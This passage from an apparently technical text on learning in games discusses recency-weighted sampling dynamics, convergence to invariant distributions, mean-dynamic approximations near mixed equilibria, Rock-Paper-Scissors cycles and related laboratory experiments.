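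When the process converges in Wasserstein distance, the average payoffs and average shares in a simulation settle down, and so does a histogram of the records with bins of reasonable width. Two runs from different starts may never produce exactly the same record, so exact agreement between runs is the wrong test of convergence.

### Short memories

The proof uses the condition on β, which rules out short memories, only to show that the process can reach every region. A unique invariant distribution does not require this. In *Invariant measures for Markov processes arising from iterated function systems*, Barnsley, Demko and colleagues (1988) proved uniqueness for processes that choose one of several maps at random in each round, with probabilities that depend on the current position. The maps must shrink distances on average, and the probabilities must stay above some positive minimum and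 vary smoothly enough. The record fits this description because each pair of actions corresponds to a map that multiplies distances by β, for any β below 1.

A theorem in *Iterated function systems with place dependent probabilities* (Ladjimi and Peigné, 2017) also gives the speed of convergence. It requires that the maps shrink distances on average, that their probabilities are Lipschitz functions of the position, and that the process has a common component. A common component is a set of maps that the process uses with at least a fixed positive probability from every position, and from which one can build a sequence that sends all positions to the same point. Trembles supply this component because, if both players repeat the same pair of actions, every starting record moves towards the record that contains only that pair. So for every β between 0 and 1, the process has one invariant distribution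 and approaches it geometrically.

The smoothness condition cannot be dropped altogether. Stenflo's *Uniqueness of invariant measures for place-dependent random iterations of functions* describes a 1993 example by Bramson and Kalikow. It amounts to a player who usually copies the majority among the most recent plays, but looks back over a random number of plays that is sometimes very large. Each action always has at least a fixed positive probability and the response varies continuously with the history, yet there is more than one invariant distribution, because a majority over a very long stretch can sustain itself. A fixed sample size rules this out by limiting how steep the response function can be.

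Short memories change the shape of the invariant distribution. In Rock-Paper-Scissors with β = 1/2, some action always has a share of at least one half in each player's record, so the records can never match the equilibrium of the unstable version, whose largest share is 13/32. The process still settles into one long-run distribution.

### The coin-tosser's record

With two actions and ε = 1, the long-run distribution of one player's record is a rescaled Bernoulli convolution, which is the distribution of the infinite sum ±1 ± β ± β² ± … with each sign decided by a fair coin toss. Mathematicians have studied Bernoulli convolutions since the 1930s, and *Recent progress on Bernoulli convolutions* (Varjú, 2016) surveys the results.

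When β is below 1/2, the newest play outweighs all the earlier ones together. At β = 0.4, this leaves a gap between 0.4 and 0.6. The second-newest play splits the interval on each side of the gap in the same way, leaving four intervals of length 0.16. Each further split removes a fifth of the remaining length, and the limit is a Cantor set, which has infinitely many points but zero length. Its dimension is log 2/log(1/β), about 0.76 here, compared with 1 for a line. At β = 1/2 the intervals just touch, and the distribution is uniform.

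Above 1/2 the intervals overlap, and the result is sensitive to the exact value of β. When β = 1/√2 (about 0.707), the weights on plays of even age halve from one to the next, so the total contribution of these plays is uniformly distributed, as at β = 1/2. The same is true of plays of odd age. The two contributions are independent and have ranges of different widths, so their sum has a density that rises linearly, stays flat in the middle and then falls linearly.

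When β is the inverse of the golden ratio, about 0.618, β + β² = 1. A heads preceded by two tails then adds as much to the record as a tails preceded by two heads. Because different histories so often produce the same record, the probability is concentrated on a set of total length zero, and the distribution has no density. Erdős proved in 1939 that this happens whenever 1/β is a Pisot number, a kind of algebraic number that includes the golden ratio. Solomyak proved in 1995 that almost every β between 1/2 and 1 gives a density. Shmerkin later showed that the exceptions form a set of dimension zero, according to *Self-similar sets and measures on the line* (2021), but for most particular values of β nobody knows whether a density exists.

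Whether a Bernoulli convolution has a density hardly matters in simulations. Bandt (2016), *The two-dimensional density of Bernoulli Convolutions*, plotted these distributions and found that the ones without a density looked less extreme than one might expect, with histogram heights never exceeding 10 for bars wider than about 10⁻⁸. Roughly, the distributions are smooth for β above 0.707 and mostly resemble a bell curve, narrowing to a spike at one half as β approaches 1. For β near 0.55, the histogram's shape depends heavily on the number of bars, so a modeller who simulates short memories should try several bar widths.

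### Without trembles

When ε = 0, some actions can have probability zero, so the argument that the process can reach every state from any starting state fails. In the coordination game with payoffs of 2 and 1, a record that contains only one action then never changes. Putting all probability on the all-A record or on the all-B record therefore gives an invariant distribution, and so does any mixture of the two.

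Play can also settle permanently on one action while the records still contain another. Suppose k is 2 and players choose A if they draw at least one A. If A has a share δ in both players' records and both play only B from now on, its share after t rounds is δβᵗ. Aurell and Karreskog calculate the chance that neither player ever draws an A as the product of (1 − δβᵗ)²ᵏ over all future rounds. This product is positive because the shares shrink geometrically. With δ = 0.01 and β = 0.9 it is 0.67, so the players choose B forever about two times in three. With any positive ε, the chance that nobody ever plays A again is zero.

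Ladjimi and Peigné give a similar example from a different process. A point x between 0 and 1 jumps to a random position on its left with probability 1 − x, and otherwise to a random position on its right. Both end points are absorbing, and every run converges to one of them. The starting position affects which one, however long the process runs.

Matching Pennies still has only one invariant distribution without trembles (ε = 0). The game has no pair of actions that both players want to repeat, so the record always drifts back to values at which both players sometimes choose each action.

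### Practical checks

Discarding the first 5/(1 − β) rounds as burn-in leaves the starting record with a weight below 1 per cent. The rule gives 50 rounds at β = 0.9 and 5,000 at β = 0.999, which is half the length of Aurell and Karreskog's Matching Pennies run. It gives 50,000 rounds for their simulation of unstable Rock-Paper-Scissors, where β = 0.9999.

Burn-in deals only with the starting record's direct weight, but that record also influenced the early plays, which influenced later ones. One can check for this by running the process from several very different records, including every record that contains only one pair of actions, and comparing the averages after burn-in. The comparison is sharper if all the runs use the same random numbers, a method Stenflo uses to prove uniqueness. Each player gets one random number per round and chooses heads if it is below their response probability.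 A player then acts differently in two runs only when the number falls between their response probabilities in those runs. In the worked example, the row player chooses heads with probability 0.633 when facing a 60 per cent record and 0.5 when facing an even one, so the choices match 87 per cent of the time. Whenever both players act alike in two runs, the distance between the records is multiplied by β. If the runs merge, the starting record no longer affects the results.

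Successive records are almost identical, so it is easy to overstate the precision of their average. For a coin-tosser with β = 0.999, 10,000 rounds contain about as much information as five independent records. Treating the 10,000 records as independent gives a standard error of 0.011 percentage points for the average share of heads, but the true figure is about half a percentage point. A safer method is to cut the run into blocks much longer than 1/(1 − β) rounds, average each block, and calculate the standard error from the spread of the block averages. Twenty blocks of 10,000 rounds would be reasonable at β = 0.999. In Matching Pennies, the players' reactions to each other change how long fluctuations last, so the figures differ, but the method still works.

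In a coordination game, all of these checks except the comparison of starting points can wrongly suggest that the process has settled. In the game with payoffs of 2 and 1, with k = 2, β = 0.9 and ε = 0.001, players who start from a record of only B both choose B until someone trembles. Each player trembles to A with probability 1/2,000 per round, so 61 per cent of 500-round runs contain no A. In those runs the 50-round burn-in is complete, every block has the same average, and the estimated error is zero.

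Although most of the short runs show play near B, the invariant distribution puts almost all of its probability near A. When a player trembles to A, the opponent is likely to draw that play before it fades and to answer with A. Each stray A leads to about two more on average, which lead to others. A takes over after roughly four in five such trembles, so the switch from B to A takes about 1,250 rounds on average. Switching back is far harder, because a player who doesn't tremble chooses B only if both draws are B.

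A run that starts from all A would have exposed the problem, since it disagrees with the run from all B, but it would not have shown which run to trust. With k = 20, β = 0.99 and ε = 0.05, a player needs seven As in a sample to choose A, and trembles keep the share of A in a mostly-B record near 2.5 per cent. Runs from both starts then stay where they are for longer than any computer could simulate. Their disagreement shows that neither has reached the invariant distribution. The probability that this distribution puts on each equilibrium has to be found by calculation instead of a longer run.

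## Working out average behaviour near a mixed equilibrium

When a game has only a mixed equilibrium, as Matching Pennies does, the record keeps fluctuating around a central point. If β is close to 1, a modeller can calculate that point and the size of the fluctuations by hand, first leaving out the randomness and then adding it back.

### The mean dynamic

Let x be the row player's share of heads in the record and y the column player's. Each player responds to the other's share, so the row player plays heads with probability R₁(y) and the column player with probability R₂(x). One round changes x by (1 − β)(a − x), where a is 1 if the row player shows heads and 0 otherwise. The mean of a is R₁(y), so the average change in x is (1 − β)(R₁(y) − x). Similarly, the average change in y is (1 − β)(R₂(x) − y).

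The mean dynamic keeps these averages, drops the chance and treats 1 − β as a small amount of time:

dx/dt = R₁(y) − x  and  dy/dt = R₂(x) − y.

Each share moves towards the current probability that players choose heads. One unit of time is 1/(1 − β) rounds, which is 10 rounds at β = 0.9 and 1,000 at β = 0.999.

In the hand simulation, with β = 0.8, k = 3 and ε = 0.1, the record after the first round was (0.60, 0.60). The average next record is (0.607, 0.553). The actual next value of x is either 0.68 or 0.48, so the random variation in a single round is much larger than the average change of 0.007.

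### Why the record follows it

The average changes outweigh the random ones because they accumulate while the random ones largely cancel. Williams splits each update into its average and a remainder that averages zero whatever has happened before. Over one unit of time, which is 1/(1 − β) rounds, the average parts add up to an amount that hardly depends on β. The remainders are uncorrelated and each has a variance of at most (1 − β)²/4, so the variance of their sum over the same period is at most (1 − β)/4. The accumulated noise therefore has a standard deviation of at most 16 percentage points at β = 0.9 and 1.6 points at β = 0.999.

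Benaïm and Weibull (2003), in *Deterministic Approximation of Stochastic Evolution in Games*, made the mean-dynamic approximation precise for a different process. They consider a population of N people for each role, in which one randomly chosen person at a time may switch action. Each switch changes the population shares by 1/N, so 1/N corresponds to 1 − β. They show that, over any fixed period, the probability that the shares ever stray more than a given distance from the mean dynamic falls exponentially as N grows.

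Aurell and Karreskog extend the result to the recency-weighted sampling process. With two actions each, the probability that the record deviates by η or more before time T is at most 4exp(−cη²), where c is proportional to e^(−γT)/(T(1 − β)) and γ depends only on the size of the game. A smaller step 1 − β makes c larger, but c shrinks quickly as T grows, so the bound gives little information about the long run.

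Benaïm and Weibull study attractors, which are points or sets that draw in every path starting nearby. A process that starts near an attractor stays there for a time that grows exponentially with N. Over an infinite time, a process with a large N spends almost all its time near states to which the mean dynamic keeps returning, such as rest points and closed loops.

A process that starts exactly on an unstable rest point can stay near it for any fixed time if the step is small enough, although one that starts slightly to the side soon leaves. A simulation that begins at the equilibrium can therefore make an unstable equilibrium look stable. If players only imitate, an action that disappears from the population never comes back, so chance eventually leaves everyone in each role playing the same action, even if the mean dynamic never reaches such a state. Trembles let lost actions return, so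 the population doesn't stay stuck there permanently.

The same equations describe play when the step shrinks over time, as Williams notes, but each unit of time then covers more rounds than the last. In fictitious play, one unit runs from round 100 to about round 272 and the next from there to about round 739, so its cycles keep lengthening.

Faure and Roth (2018), in *Stochastic approximations of set-valued dynamical systems*, study processes with shrinking steps, including those in which players best-respond exactly and their response jumps. Such a process has a positive chance of converging to an attractor if, however late in the run, it can still enter the attractor's basin of attraction. They assume that the sum of exp(−c/step) over all rounds is finite for every positive c, which holds for steps of 1/t but not for a constant step.

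### Where the average motion stops

At a rest point of the mean dynamic, x = R₁(y) and y = R₂(x), so players who sample from the record of past play choose each action as often as it already appears there. Martin Osborne and Ariel Rubinstein introduced this condition in 2003 as sampling equilibrium and applied it to voting. A sampling equilibrium is usually not a Nash equilibrium.

In the following game the row player earns 4 for matching on heads but only 1 for matching on tails.

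| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | 4, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Tails | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

The row player is indifferent when the column player shows heads with probability 0.2, and the column player is indifferent when the row player shows heads half the time. The only Nash equilibrium is therefore (0.5, 0.2).

With k = 1, the row player copies the one action in their sample, and the column player plays the opposite of the one in theirs. At a rest point, x = y and y = 1 − x, so the rest point is (1/2, 1/2). This holds for any payoffs that make one player want to match and the other want to mismatch.

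With k = 3, a single heads in the sample is a share of 1/3, above 0.2, so the row player chooses heads unless all three draws are tails. The column player chooses heads if the sample contains at most one heads. Without trembles,

R₁(y) = 1 − (1 − y)³  and  R₂(x) = (1 − x)³ + 3x(1 − x)².

At the Nash record (0.5, 0.2), the row player chooses heads with probability 0.488, which nearly keeps x in place. The column player faces an even record and chooses heads half the time, far more often than the 0.2 that would keep y in place. So y rises, and the row player draws heads more often. This raises x, which makes the column player choose heads less often. The two movements balance at about (0.643, 0.291).

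| Sample size | Row player's share of heads | Column player's share of heads |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.618 | 0.382 |
| 3 | 0.643 | 0.291 |
| 4 | 0.677 | 0.246 |
| 6 | 0.604 | 0.311 |
| 21 | 0.577 | 0.237 |
| Nash equilibrium | 0.500 | 0.200 |

The approach to the Nash equilibrium is uneven because one heads is enough to persuade the row player when k is 4, but it takes two when k is 6.

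In the Nash equilibrium, the extra payoff for matching on heads changes only the column player's behaviour. In a sampling equilibrium with more than one draw, it also changes the row player's, and experiments can test this difference. Neither player is best-responding at (0.643, 0.291). The row player earns 1.00 but would earn 1.16 by always playing heads, and the column player earns 0.56 but would earn 0.64 by always playing tails. Both still earn more than in the Nash equilibrium, where they earn 0.80 and 0.50.

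Aurell and Karreskog state that the rest point approaches the Nash equilibrium as k grows without limit. But trembles keep every action's probability at or above ε/2, so with ε = 0.05 the record cannot settle at an equilibrium that uses some action only 1 per cent of the time.

### Why games with two actions settle

If a two-by-two game has only a mixed equilibrium, one player wants to match and the other to differ, so R₁ rises with y and R₂ falls with x. Then R₁(R₂(x)) falls as x rises and equals x at only one point, so the mean dynamic has a single rest point. It remains to show that the dynamic reaches this point instead of circling it forever.

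As the mean dynamic moves a small patch of possible starting records, the patch's area grows or shrinks at a proportional rate called the divergence, which is the derivative of dx/dt with respect to x plus the derivative of dy/dt with respect to y. R₁ depends only on y and R₂ only on x, so the divergence is −1 − 1 = −2 everywhere. After time t, every patch has e^(−2t) times its original area.

By Bendixson's criterion, the mean dynamic cannot follow a closed loop. Records that start inside such a loop could never cross it, so the patch inside would have to keep its area, but every patch shrinks. The same reasoning rules out a path that leaves the rest point and later returns to it. By the Poincaré–Bendixson theorem, a path that stays in a bounded part of the plane must then converge to the rest point.

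The argument requires only smooth response functions that depend on the opponent's record alone, so it also works for logit responses. It does not use the sample size or the tremble probability.

Aurell and Karreskog offer a different proof, meant for games of any size, and it has a gap. They try to show that the record's distance from a rest point never increases. Let d be the vector from the rest point to the current record and F the direction in which the mean dynamic moves. Half the squared distance changes at the rate d·F, so they need d·F never to be positive. At one step they expand

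½|F + d|² = ½|F|² + ½|d|² + d·F

and drop the last term to obtain an upper bound. This is valid only if d·F is zero or negative, which is the thing to be proved.

The general claim is also false. With k = 4 and no trembles, the coordination game with payoffs of 2 and 1 has a rest point where A's share is about 23 per cent in both records. If both shares start slightly above that, they rise until both records contain almost only A.

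Elsewhere in the same paper there is a sound argument for two-by-two games. Write (x*, y*) for the rest point and measure the distance from it by

H = ∫(R₁(v) − x*)dv + ∫(y* − R₂(u))du,

where v runs from y* to y and u runs from x* to x. H is zero at the rest point and positive everywhere else. When H is differentiated along the mean dynamic, the terms that mix the two players' reactions cancel, which leaves

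dH/dt = −(R₁(y) − x*)(y − y*) − (y* − R₂(x))(x − x*).

Both products are positive away from the rest point, because R₁ rises and R₂ falls, so H always decreases, at least as fast as e^(−t). Aurell and Karreskog apply a slightly adjusted version of H to the random process and find that the record's average squared distance from the rest point is at most of order 1 − β in the long run.

### The concentration theorem

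Their main result on mixed equilibria is stronger. For a two-by-two game with only a mixed equilibrium and β above 1/2, the long-run probability that either share is at least η away from its rest value is at most of order

exp(−Kη²/(1 − β)),

where K is a positive constant. Halving the step size doubles the exponent. The theorem needs the mean dynamic to converge from every starting record, and the area argument supplies this in place of the faulty lemma.

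The theorem does not provide a value for K. The proof first fixes η and then chooses a horizon long enough for the mean dynamic to come within η/2 of the rest point from any start. A smaller η requires a longer horizon, which makes K smaller. So the proof shows that the record concentrates as β approaches 1, but not how widely it spreads at a given β.

Aurell and Karreskog compared the bound with simulations of the unstable Rock-Paper-Scissors game, which the theorem does not cover, and found clear agreement for K = 3, η = 0.01 and values of β from 0.9 upwards. Most of that range is a weak test, however, because the bound's exponential is still 0.97 at β = 0.99 and 0.74 at β = 0.999, and falls to 0.05 only near β = 0.9999.

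The result also extends to larger games in which every minimal CURB block either contains one action per player or is a two-by-two block with only a mixed equilibrium. As trembles become rare, the long-run probability of being at least η away from the rest points of all these blocks is at most of order (1 − β)/η². This bound shrinks much more slowly than the exponential one.

### How large a sample the memory can support

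The mean dynamic assumes tiny steps, and a real step has a fixed size. If players respond steeply, a step can overshoot. To see when, take Matching Pennies, let u = x − 1/2 and w = y − 1/2, and replace each response function by a straight line with its slope at one half. The row player's slope is s and the column player's is −s. On average, one round gives

new u = βu + (1 − β)sw  and  new w = βw − (1 − β)su.

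Squaring both and adding them, the terms in uw cancel, and the squared distance from the rest point changes by the factor β² + (1 − β)²s². It shrinks if

s² < (1 + β)/(1 − β).

The right-hand side is the effective number of observations in the record, which is 19 when β = 0.9. For large k and no trembles, s² is about 2k/π, so the sample can be about 1.57 times the effective number of observations.

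| β | Effective observations | Largest stable k, no trembles |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 9 | 14 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 30 |
| 0.99 | 199 | 312 |
| 0.999 | 1,999 | 3,140 |

Trembles flatten the response and raise the limit slightly. With β = 0.9 and ε = 0.05, the limit is 32. In other two-by-two games with only a mixed equilibrium, the absolute value of the product of the two slopes replaces s². At the rest point (0.643, 0.291) of the asymmetric game with k = 3, the slopes are 1.51 and −1.38, and the condition holds for any β above 0.35.

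Beyond the limit, the average update moves the record away from the rest point until the response curve flattens, and the record then circles the rest point. The extreme case is the eight-round cycle at β = 0.8, where players respond to the whole record. The size of the step causes these cycles, whereas cycles in games like unstable Rock-Paper-Scissors can persist however small the step is.

### How far the record wanders

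To put chance back in, let v be the long-run variance of each player's share in Matching Pennies. Each round, the row player's deviation becomes

new u = βu + (1 − β)(a − 1/2).

Since a is 0 or 1, the square of a − 1/2 is always 1/4. Squaring the update and averaging gives β²v + (1 − β)²/4 plus 2β(1 − β) times the average of u(R₁(y) − 1/2). While the response curve is close to a straight line, this last average is s times the average of uw. The column player's equation contains the same term with a minus sign. Adding the two equations cancels it, so v = β²v + (1 − β)²/4, or

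v = (1 − β)/(4(1 + β)).

The slope has dropped out. The players' reactions leave the spread as it would be if both tossed coins.

A tempting shortcut is to add noise of constant variance 1/4 to the straight-line update. That gives

v = ((1 − β)/4)/((1 + β) − (1 − β)s²),

which is too large. A player who leans towards heads is more predictable than a coin, and the shortcut ignores this. The case k = 1 makes the error visible, because the response is then exactly a straight line with a slope of 1. At β = 1/2 the shortcut gives a variance of 0.125, but the true figure is 1/12, about 0.083.

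The two formulas give nearly the same result when memory is long. With β = 0.999, k = 20 and ε = 0.05, the slope is 3.35 and both formulas give a standard deviation of 0.0112, or about 1.1 percentage points.

This figure also gives a rough estimate of K. If the deviations roughly follow a bell curve, the probability of a deviation beyond η falls like exp(−η²/(2v)), which is close to exp(−4η²/(1 − β)) when β is near 1. So K is about 4 in Matching Pennies, close to the 3 that Aurell and Karreskog used for Rock-Paper-Scissors.

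Players may not choose heads about half the time even when the record is near one half. With β = 0.999, the row player chooses heads with probability 0.54 when the record is one standard deviation above one half. With β = 0.9 and the same k and ε, the standard deviation is about 11 percentage points, and the row player chooses heads with probability 0.83 when the record is that far above one half. Play with β = 0.9 matches the equilibrium only on average over time.

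The stability limit is the point at which the standard deviation times the slope equals 1/2. By then, ordinary chance movements in the record can swing players from almost never choosing heads to almost always choosing it, so a simulation with k slightly below the limit will look much like one with k slightly above it.

### Comparing with the simulations

Reactions do change the timing of the fluctuations. In the linear update, a deviation shrinks by a factor of roughly β each round and circles the rest point about once every 2π/((1 − β)s) rounds. With β = 0.999, k = 20 and ε = 0.05, a circle takes about 1,900 rounds, after which about 15 per cent of the deviation is left.

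A high share of heads tends to lead to a low one, so the variance of the long-run average is smaller than a coin-tosser's by a factor of 1 + s², about 12 here. Over 10,000 rounds, the standard error of the average share of heads is about 0.14 percentage points, compared with 0.5 for the coin-tosser.

Aurell and Karreskog's run with these parameters started from records of a single action. The mean dynamic takes roughly 4,000 of the 10,000 rounds to bring such a start within the usual noise. After that, the theory predicts irregular waves of about one percentage point, which would hardly show on a plot that runs from 0 to 1. This is consistent with their run, which showed no cycling.

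The same calculation explains why their run with a window of 1,000 rounds did cycle. Suppose that the column player's probability of heads follows a small wave with a period twice the window's length. The record averages over half a wave, so its own wave is 2/π times as high and lags by a quarter of a period. The row player's response multiplies the height by s. The column player reacts to the row player's record with another quarter-period lag and the opposite sign, which brings the wave back in step with the original. The wave grows if 2s/π is above 1, or s is above about 1.57. With long windows, s is just below this limit for samples of three or four plays and above it for samples of five or more. The condition does not depend on the window's length, so lengthening the window does not prevent cycling.

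When the step is tiny, a discounted record always lags behind a wave by less than a quarter of its period, so the two reactions never line up and every wave dies out. With larger steps, the one-round delay before a new play enters the record adds to the lag, and a steep enough response can then sustain a wave, which gives the same limit on k as before.

### More than two actions

The area argument does not extend to larger games. When each player has three actions, two numbers describe each player's record, so the mean dynamic moves in four dimensions. Volumes still shrink everywhere, but in four dimensions they can shrink onto a closed loop.

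Williams lists earlier results showing that, under payoff shocks, stochastic fictitious play converges in some larger games, including zero-sum games and partnership games, where the players' interests coincide. He also proves a conjecture of Fudenberg and Kreps that the only equilibrium of Shapley's three-by-three game is unstable when the shocks are small. Aurell and Karreskog expect their results to extend to zero-sum and potential games, among others, but have not proved it. To do so, they would need to know how fast the mean dynamic converges, because the record has to reach the rest point of a block before trembles carry it out of the block.

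## Recognising persistent cycles

Shapley's 1964 game was the first known case in which the mean dynamic follows a closed loop around the only equilibrium forever. Benaïm, Hofbauer and Hopkins worked out average play on such a loop in *Learning in Games with Unstable Equilibria* (2009), with the unstable Rock-Paper-Scissors game as one example. In their model, members of one large population meet random partners every round and all see the same record, so a single list of shares describes everyone's beliefs.

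### Once round the triangle

If the record has shares (r, p, s) of rock, paper and scissors, rock earns s − 3p on average, paper earns r − 2s and scissors earns p − 3r. At (6, 1, 3)/10, rock and paper both earn 0 and scissors earns −1.7. A slight increase in paper makes paper the only best response, so everyone plays it and the record moves straight towards all paper. The shares of rock and scissors shrink in proportion until the record reaches (2, 6, 1)/9, where scissors earns as much as paper. Everyone then plays scissors until (1, 3, 9)/13, where rock earns as much as scissors, and then rock until the record is back at (6, 1, 3)/10.

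At each corner, two actions tie with an expected payoff of 0, which is enough to calculate the corners. For example, rock and paper tie at 0 when s = 3p and r = 2s, so r : p : s = 6 : 1 : 3.

Under the mean dynamic, nearly every record converges to this triangle. Each action earns 0 against itself, so while everyone plays one action, its expected payoff against the record shrinks towards 0 like e⁻ᵗ. The best available payoff therefore approaches 0. At the equilibrium every action earns −17/32, so a record that starts close to it must move away. In a related game, where a win earns 2 or 3 and a loss earns −1, the equilibrium payoff is +17/32 and the record spirals inwards.

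The time spent on each side follows from how much the shares of the two unused actions shrink. On the paper side, rock's share falls from 6/10 to 2/9, a factor of 2.7, which takes ln 2.7 units of time.

| Everyone plays | From | To | Unused shares shrink by a factor of | Time | Share of the circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper | (6, 1, 3)/10 | (2, 6, 1)/9 | 2.70 | 0.993 | 34.4% |
| Scissors | (2, 6, 1)/9 | (1, 3, 9)/13 | 2.89 | 1.061 | 36.7% |
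| Rock | (1, 3, 9)/13 | (6, 1, 3)/10 | 2.31 | 0.836 | 28.9% |

The average over one circuit, which Benaïm and colleagues call the TASP (time average of the Shapley polygon), is about (0.29, 0.34, 0.37). The Nash equilibrium is (0.281, 0.313, 0.406), which is within four percentage points in each component. Payoffs differ more. On the triangle everyone plays the same action at any moment and earns 0, while in equilibrium they would lose 17/32 a round.

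### Why discounting lets the average settle

The three shrink factors multiply to 18, so a circuit takes ln 18, or 2.89, units of time. Under fictitious play, each unit of time multiplies the number of rounds by about 2.72, so each circuit multiplies it by 18. If the record is at (6, 1, 3)/10 after round 100, everyone plays paper until round 270, scissors until round 780 and rock until round 1,800. The next circuit ends at round 32,400. Because fictitious play weights all rounds equally, the record is also the average of past play, so the average share of scissors swings between 11 and 69 per cent forever.

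With a constant β, a circuit takes about 289 rounds at β = 0.99 and 28,900 at β = 0.9999, and later circuits are no longer than earlier ones. The record keeps going round the triangle, but its average over many circuits approaches its average over one. Average play and the average record also converge. Each round changes the record by 1 − β times the gap between play and record, and no share of the record can change by more than 1 in total, so after t rounds the two averages differ by at most 1/((1 − β)t) in each share.

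Benaïm and colleagues prove this for almost all starting records in monocyclic games that have an equilibrium that uses every action and has a negative payoff. In a monocyclic game, ties have a payoff of 0, each action beats exactly one other, these wins form a single cycle, and every other pairing gives a negative payoff.

The theorem takes the number of rounds to infinity at a fixed β, then takes β to 1. The order matters because, with the limits reversed, the record would barely leave its starting point in any fixed number of rounds. At a fixed β, average play settles near the TASP but not exactly on it. In the extreme case of β = 0, players respond only to the last round, so they cycle through paper, scissors, rock and use each action a third of the time. For stochastic fictitious play, the payoff noise must also shrink to zero along with the step size.

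### Small samples can stop the cycle

Aurell and Karreskog simulated the same game with β at 0.9999 and no trembles. The record stayed close to the equilibrium with samples of 20, but circled when players best-responded to the whole record. They report that the sampling process also circles when k is larger, but do not say how large k has to be.

A linear calculation gives an answer. Suppose the record strays slightly from its rest point. The fading of old plays pulls it back with strength 1, while the players' response pushes it partly sideways, which makes it rotate, and partly outwards. With steps this small, the rest point is stable if the outward push is below 1. To find the push, let q(R) be the probability that a player chooses rock when one entry in the sample is certainly rock and the other k − 1 come from the record. Define q(P) and q(S) in the same way. The outward push is then

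(k/2) × (q(R) + q(P) + q(S) − 1).

With k = 1, a player never answers an action with the same action, so all three probabilities are 0 and the push is −1/2. With k = 2, a player who has drawn a rock chooses rock only if the other draw is scissors, so q(R) = s. Similarly, q(P) = r and q(S) = p. These add up to 1, so the push is 0 for every record.

| Sample size | Outward push at the rest point |
|---|---|
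| 1 | −0.50 |
| 2 | 0 |
| 20 | 0.60 |
| 30 | 0.84 |
| 40 | 0.99 |

The push grows roughly as the square root of k, and the rest point becomes unstable at about k = 40. Trembles multiply the push by 1 − ε, so a 5 per cent tremble rate raises this threshold to about k = 45. At k = 20 and β = 0.9999, a small displacement from the rest point shrinks by about a third every 10,000 rounds, which fits the simulation.

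Aurell and Karreskog's model has two roles with separate records, while the model of Benaïm and colleagues has a single population, but the limit is the same. The push on a difference between the two records has the opposite sign, so near the rest point the difference dies out and the records move together.

Small samples stabilise play because they lead players to choose different actions. When the record leans towards scissors, players who see all of it all switch to rock. Players who each see only 20 draws from it see different mixtures, so some still choose paper or scissors, and the record changes less sharply.

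*Memory and limit cycles in rock-scissors-paper* (Burridge, 2015) found a related threshold in a zero-sum version of the game. Players remember the plays of their last m opponents and, after each encounter, shift their mixed strategy a small fraction of the way towards a best response. Cycles appear when that fraction times m² exceeds a critical value. In a group of 100 players with m = 100, the oscillations died out when the fraction was 0.0005 and persisted when it was 0.001. The cause is partly different, because a longer memory in this model also contains older information.

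Burridge then let successful players spread by occasionally turning the less successful player in a pair into a copy of the other. The population began with one player with a memory of 100 and 199 players with a memory of 10. The long-memory players multiplied because their estimates were less noisy. Once there were enough of them, play began to cycle and their older information put them at a disadvantage. The two types balanced near the point where cycles start.

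### A test with a fourth action

The TASP and the Nash equilibrium are so close in the Rock-Paper-Scissors game that average play is a poor way to distinguish them. In *Testing the TASP*, Cason, Friedman and Hopkins (2010) added a fourth action, called Dumb, that makes the two predictions very different. The table gives the row player's payoffs in experimental francs.

| Situation | Unstable game | Stable game |
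|---|---|---|
| Rock, paper or scissors against itself | 90 | 60 |
| Against the action it beats | 120 | 150 |
| Against the action that beats it | 0 | 0 |
| Against Dumb | 20 | 20 |
| Dumb against rock, paper or scissors | 90 | 90 |
| Dumb against Dumb | 0 | 0 |

Both games have the same equilibrium, in which players choose Dumb half the time and each other action one sixth of the time, and earn 45. In the unstable game, losing earns 90 less than a tie and winning only 30 more, so learning should move away from this mixture. Dumb is attractive when rock, paper and scissors are about equally common, since each of those then earns an average of 70 against the three. But once beliefs swing widely enough, one of the three earns more than Dumb, and the share of Dumb falls. The TASP is one third each for rock, paper and scissors and zero for Dumb.

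In each session, twelve subjects played 80 rounds with randomly matched partners. After each round they saw how many of the twelve had chosen each action. Half the sessions paid 2.5 times as much per franc as the others, because theory predicts that stronger incentives make choices less noisy, which should raise the share of Dumb in the stable game and lower it in the unstable one. Each combination of game and payment had three sessions, for 144 subjects in all.

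| Treatment | Share choosing Dumb | In the last five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Unstable game, high pay | 26.3% | 35.6% |
| Unstable game, low pay | 36.8% | 43.9% |
| Stable game, high pay | 37.8% | 42.8% |
| Stable game, low pay | 42.0% | 42.8% |

The result supports the theory's ranking of the games but not its predicted share of Dumb. Subjects chose Dumb least in the unstable game with high pay, and at that pay level the difference between the games was statistically significant. Nash equilibrium cannot explain this difference, because the games have the same equilibrium, and neither can quantal response equilibrium, which allows for noisy choices. However, the share of Dumb tended to rise over time in every treatment, whereas the theory predicts that it eventually falls to 0 in the unstable game.

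To check whether 80 rounds were too few, Cason and colleagues ran six sessions of 160 rounds with another 72 subjects. In the unstable game the share of Dumb levelled off between 33 and 40 per cent. In the stable game it was higher, and the estimated long-run share did not differ significantly from one half.

Players may have kept choosing Dumb because they responded only weakly to payoffs. Under a logit response, the equilibrium of the unstable game is unstable only when the precision λ is above about 0.17 per franc, and Cason and colleagues estimated values well below that in every treatment. But the continuous-time theory predicts no cycle at such low precision, so the difference between the two games needs another explanation. Cason and colleagues' simulations of twelve learners over 80 rounds partly explain it, because the games began to differ at a lower λ than in the theory.

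Subjects also reported their beliefs each round. In the unstable game with high pay, the round-to-round changes in beliefs were only 2 per cent smaller in the second half than in the first, compared with 20 to 27 per cent smaller in the other treatments. This pattern is expected if beliefs settle in every treatment except the one where learning should diverge.

### Cycles in continuous time

*Cycles and Instability in a Rock-Paper-Scissors Population Game* (Cason, Friedman and Hopkins, 2013) reports a later experiment that found much clearer cycles. Groups of eight subjects played three-minute periods, and each subject's payoff depended on the average strategy in the group. Subjects clicked on a triangle to choose any mixture of the three actions, and colours on the triangle showed what each mixture would currently earn. In some treatments the chosen mixture took effect at once, in others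 the subject's mixture moved gradually towards it, and in others everyone chose at the same time every nine seconds.

Two of the games, one stable and one unstable, had the same equilibrium of 25 per cent rock, 25 per cent paper and 50 per cent scissors, with an average payoff of 48. In the unstable game, wins added 12, 12 and 6 to the payoff from a tie, and losses subtracted 60, 60 and 30. In the stable game, wins added 60, 60 and 30, and losses subtracted 12, 12 and 6. A third game was the unstable one with the direction of the cycle reversed.

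| Prediction or treatment | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
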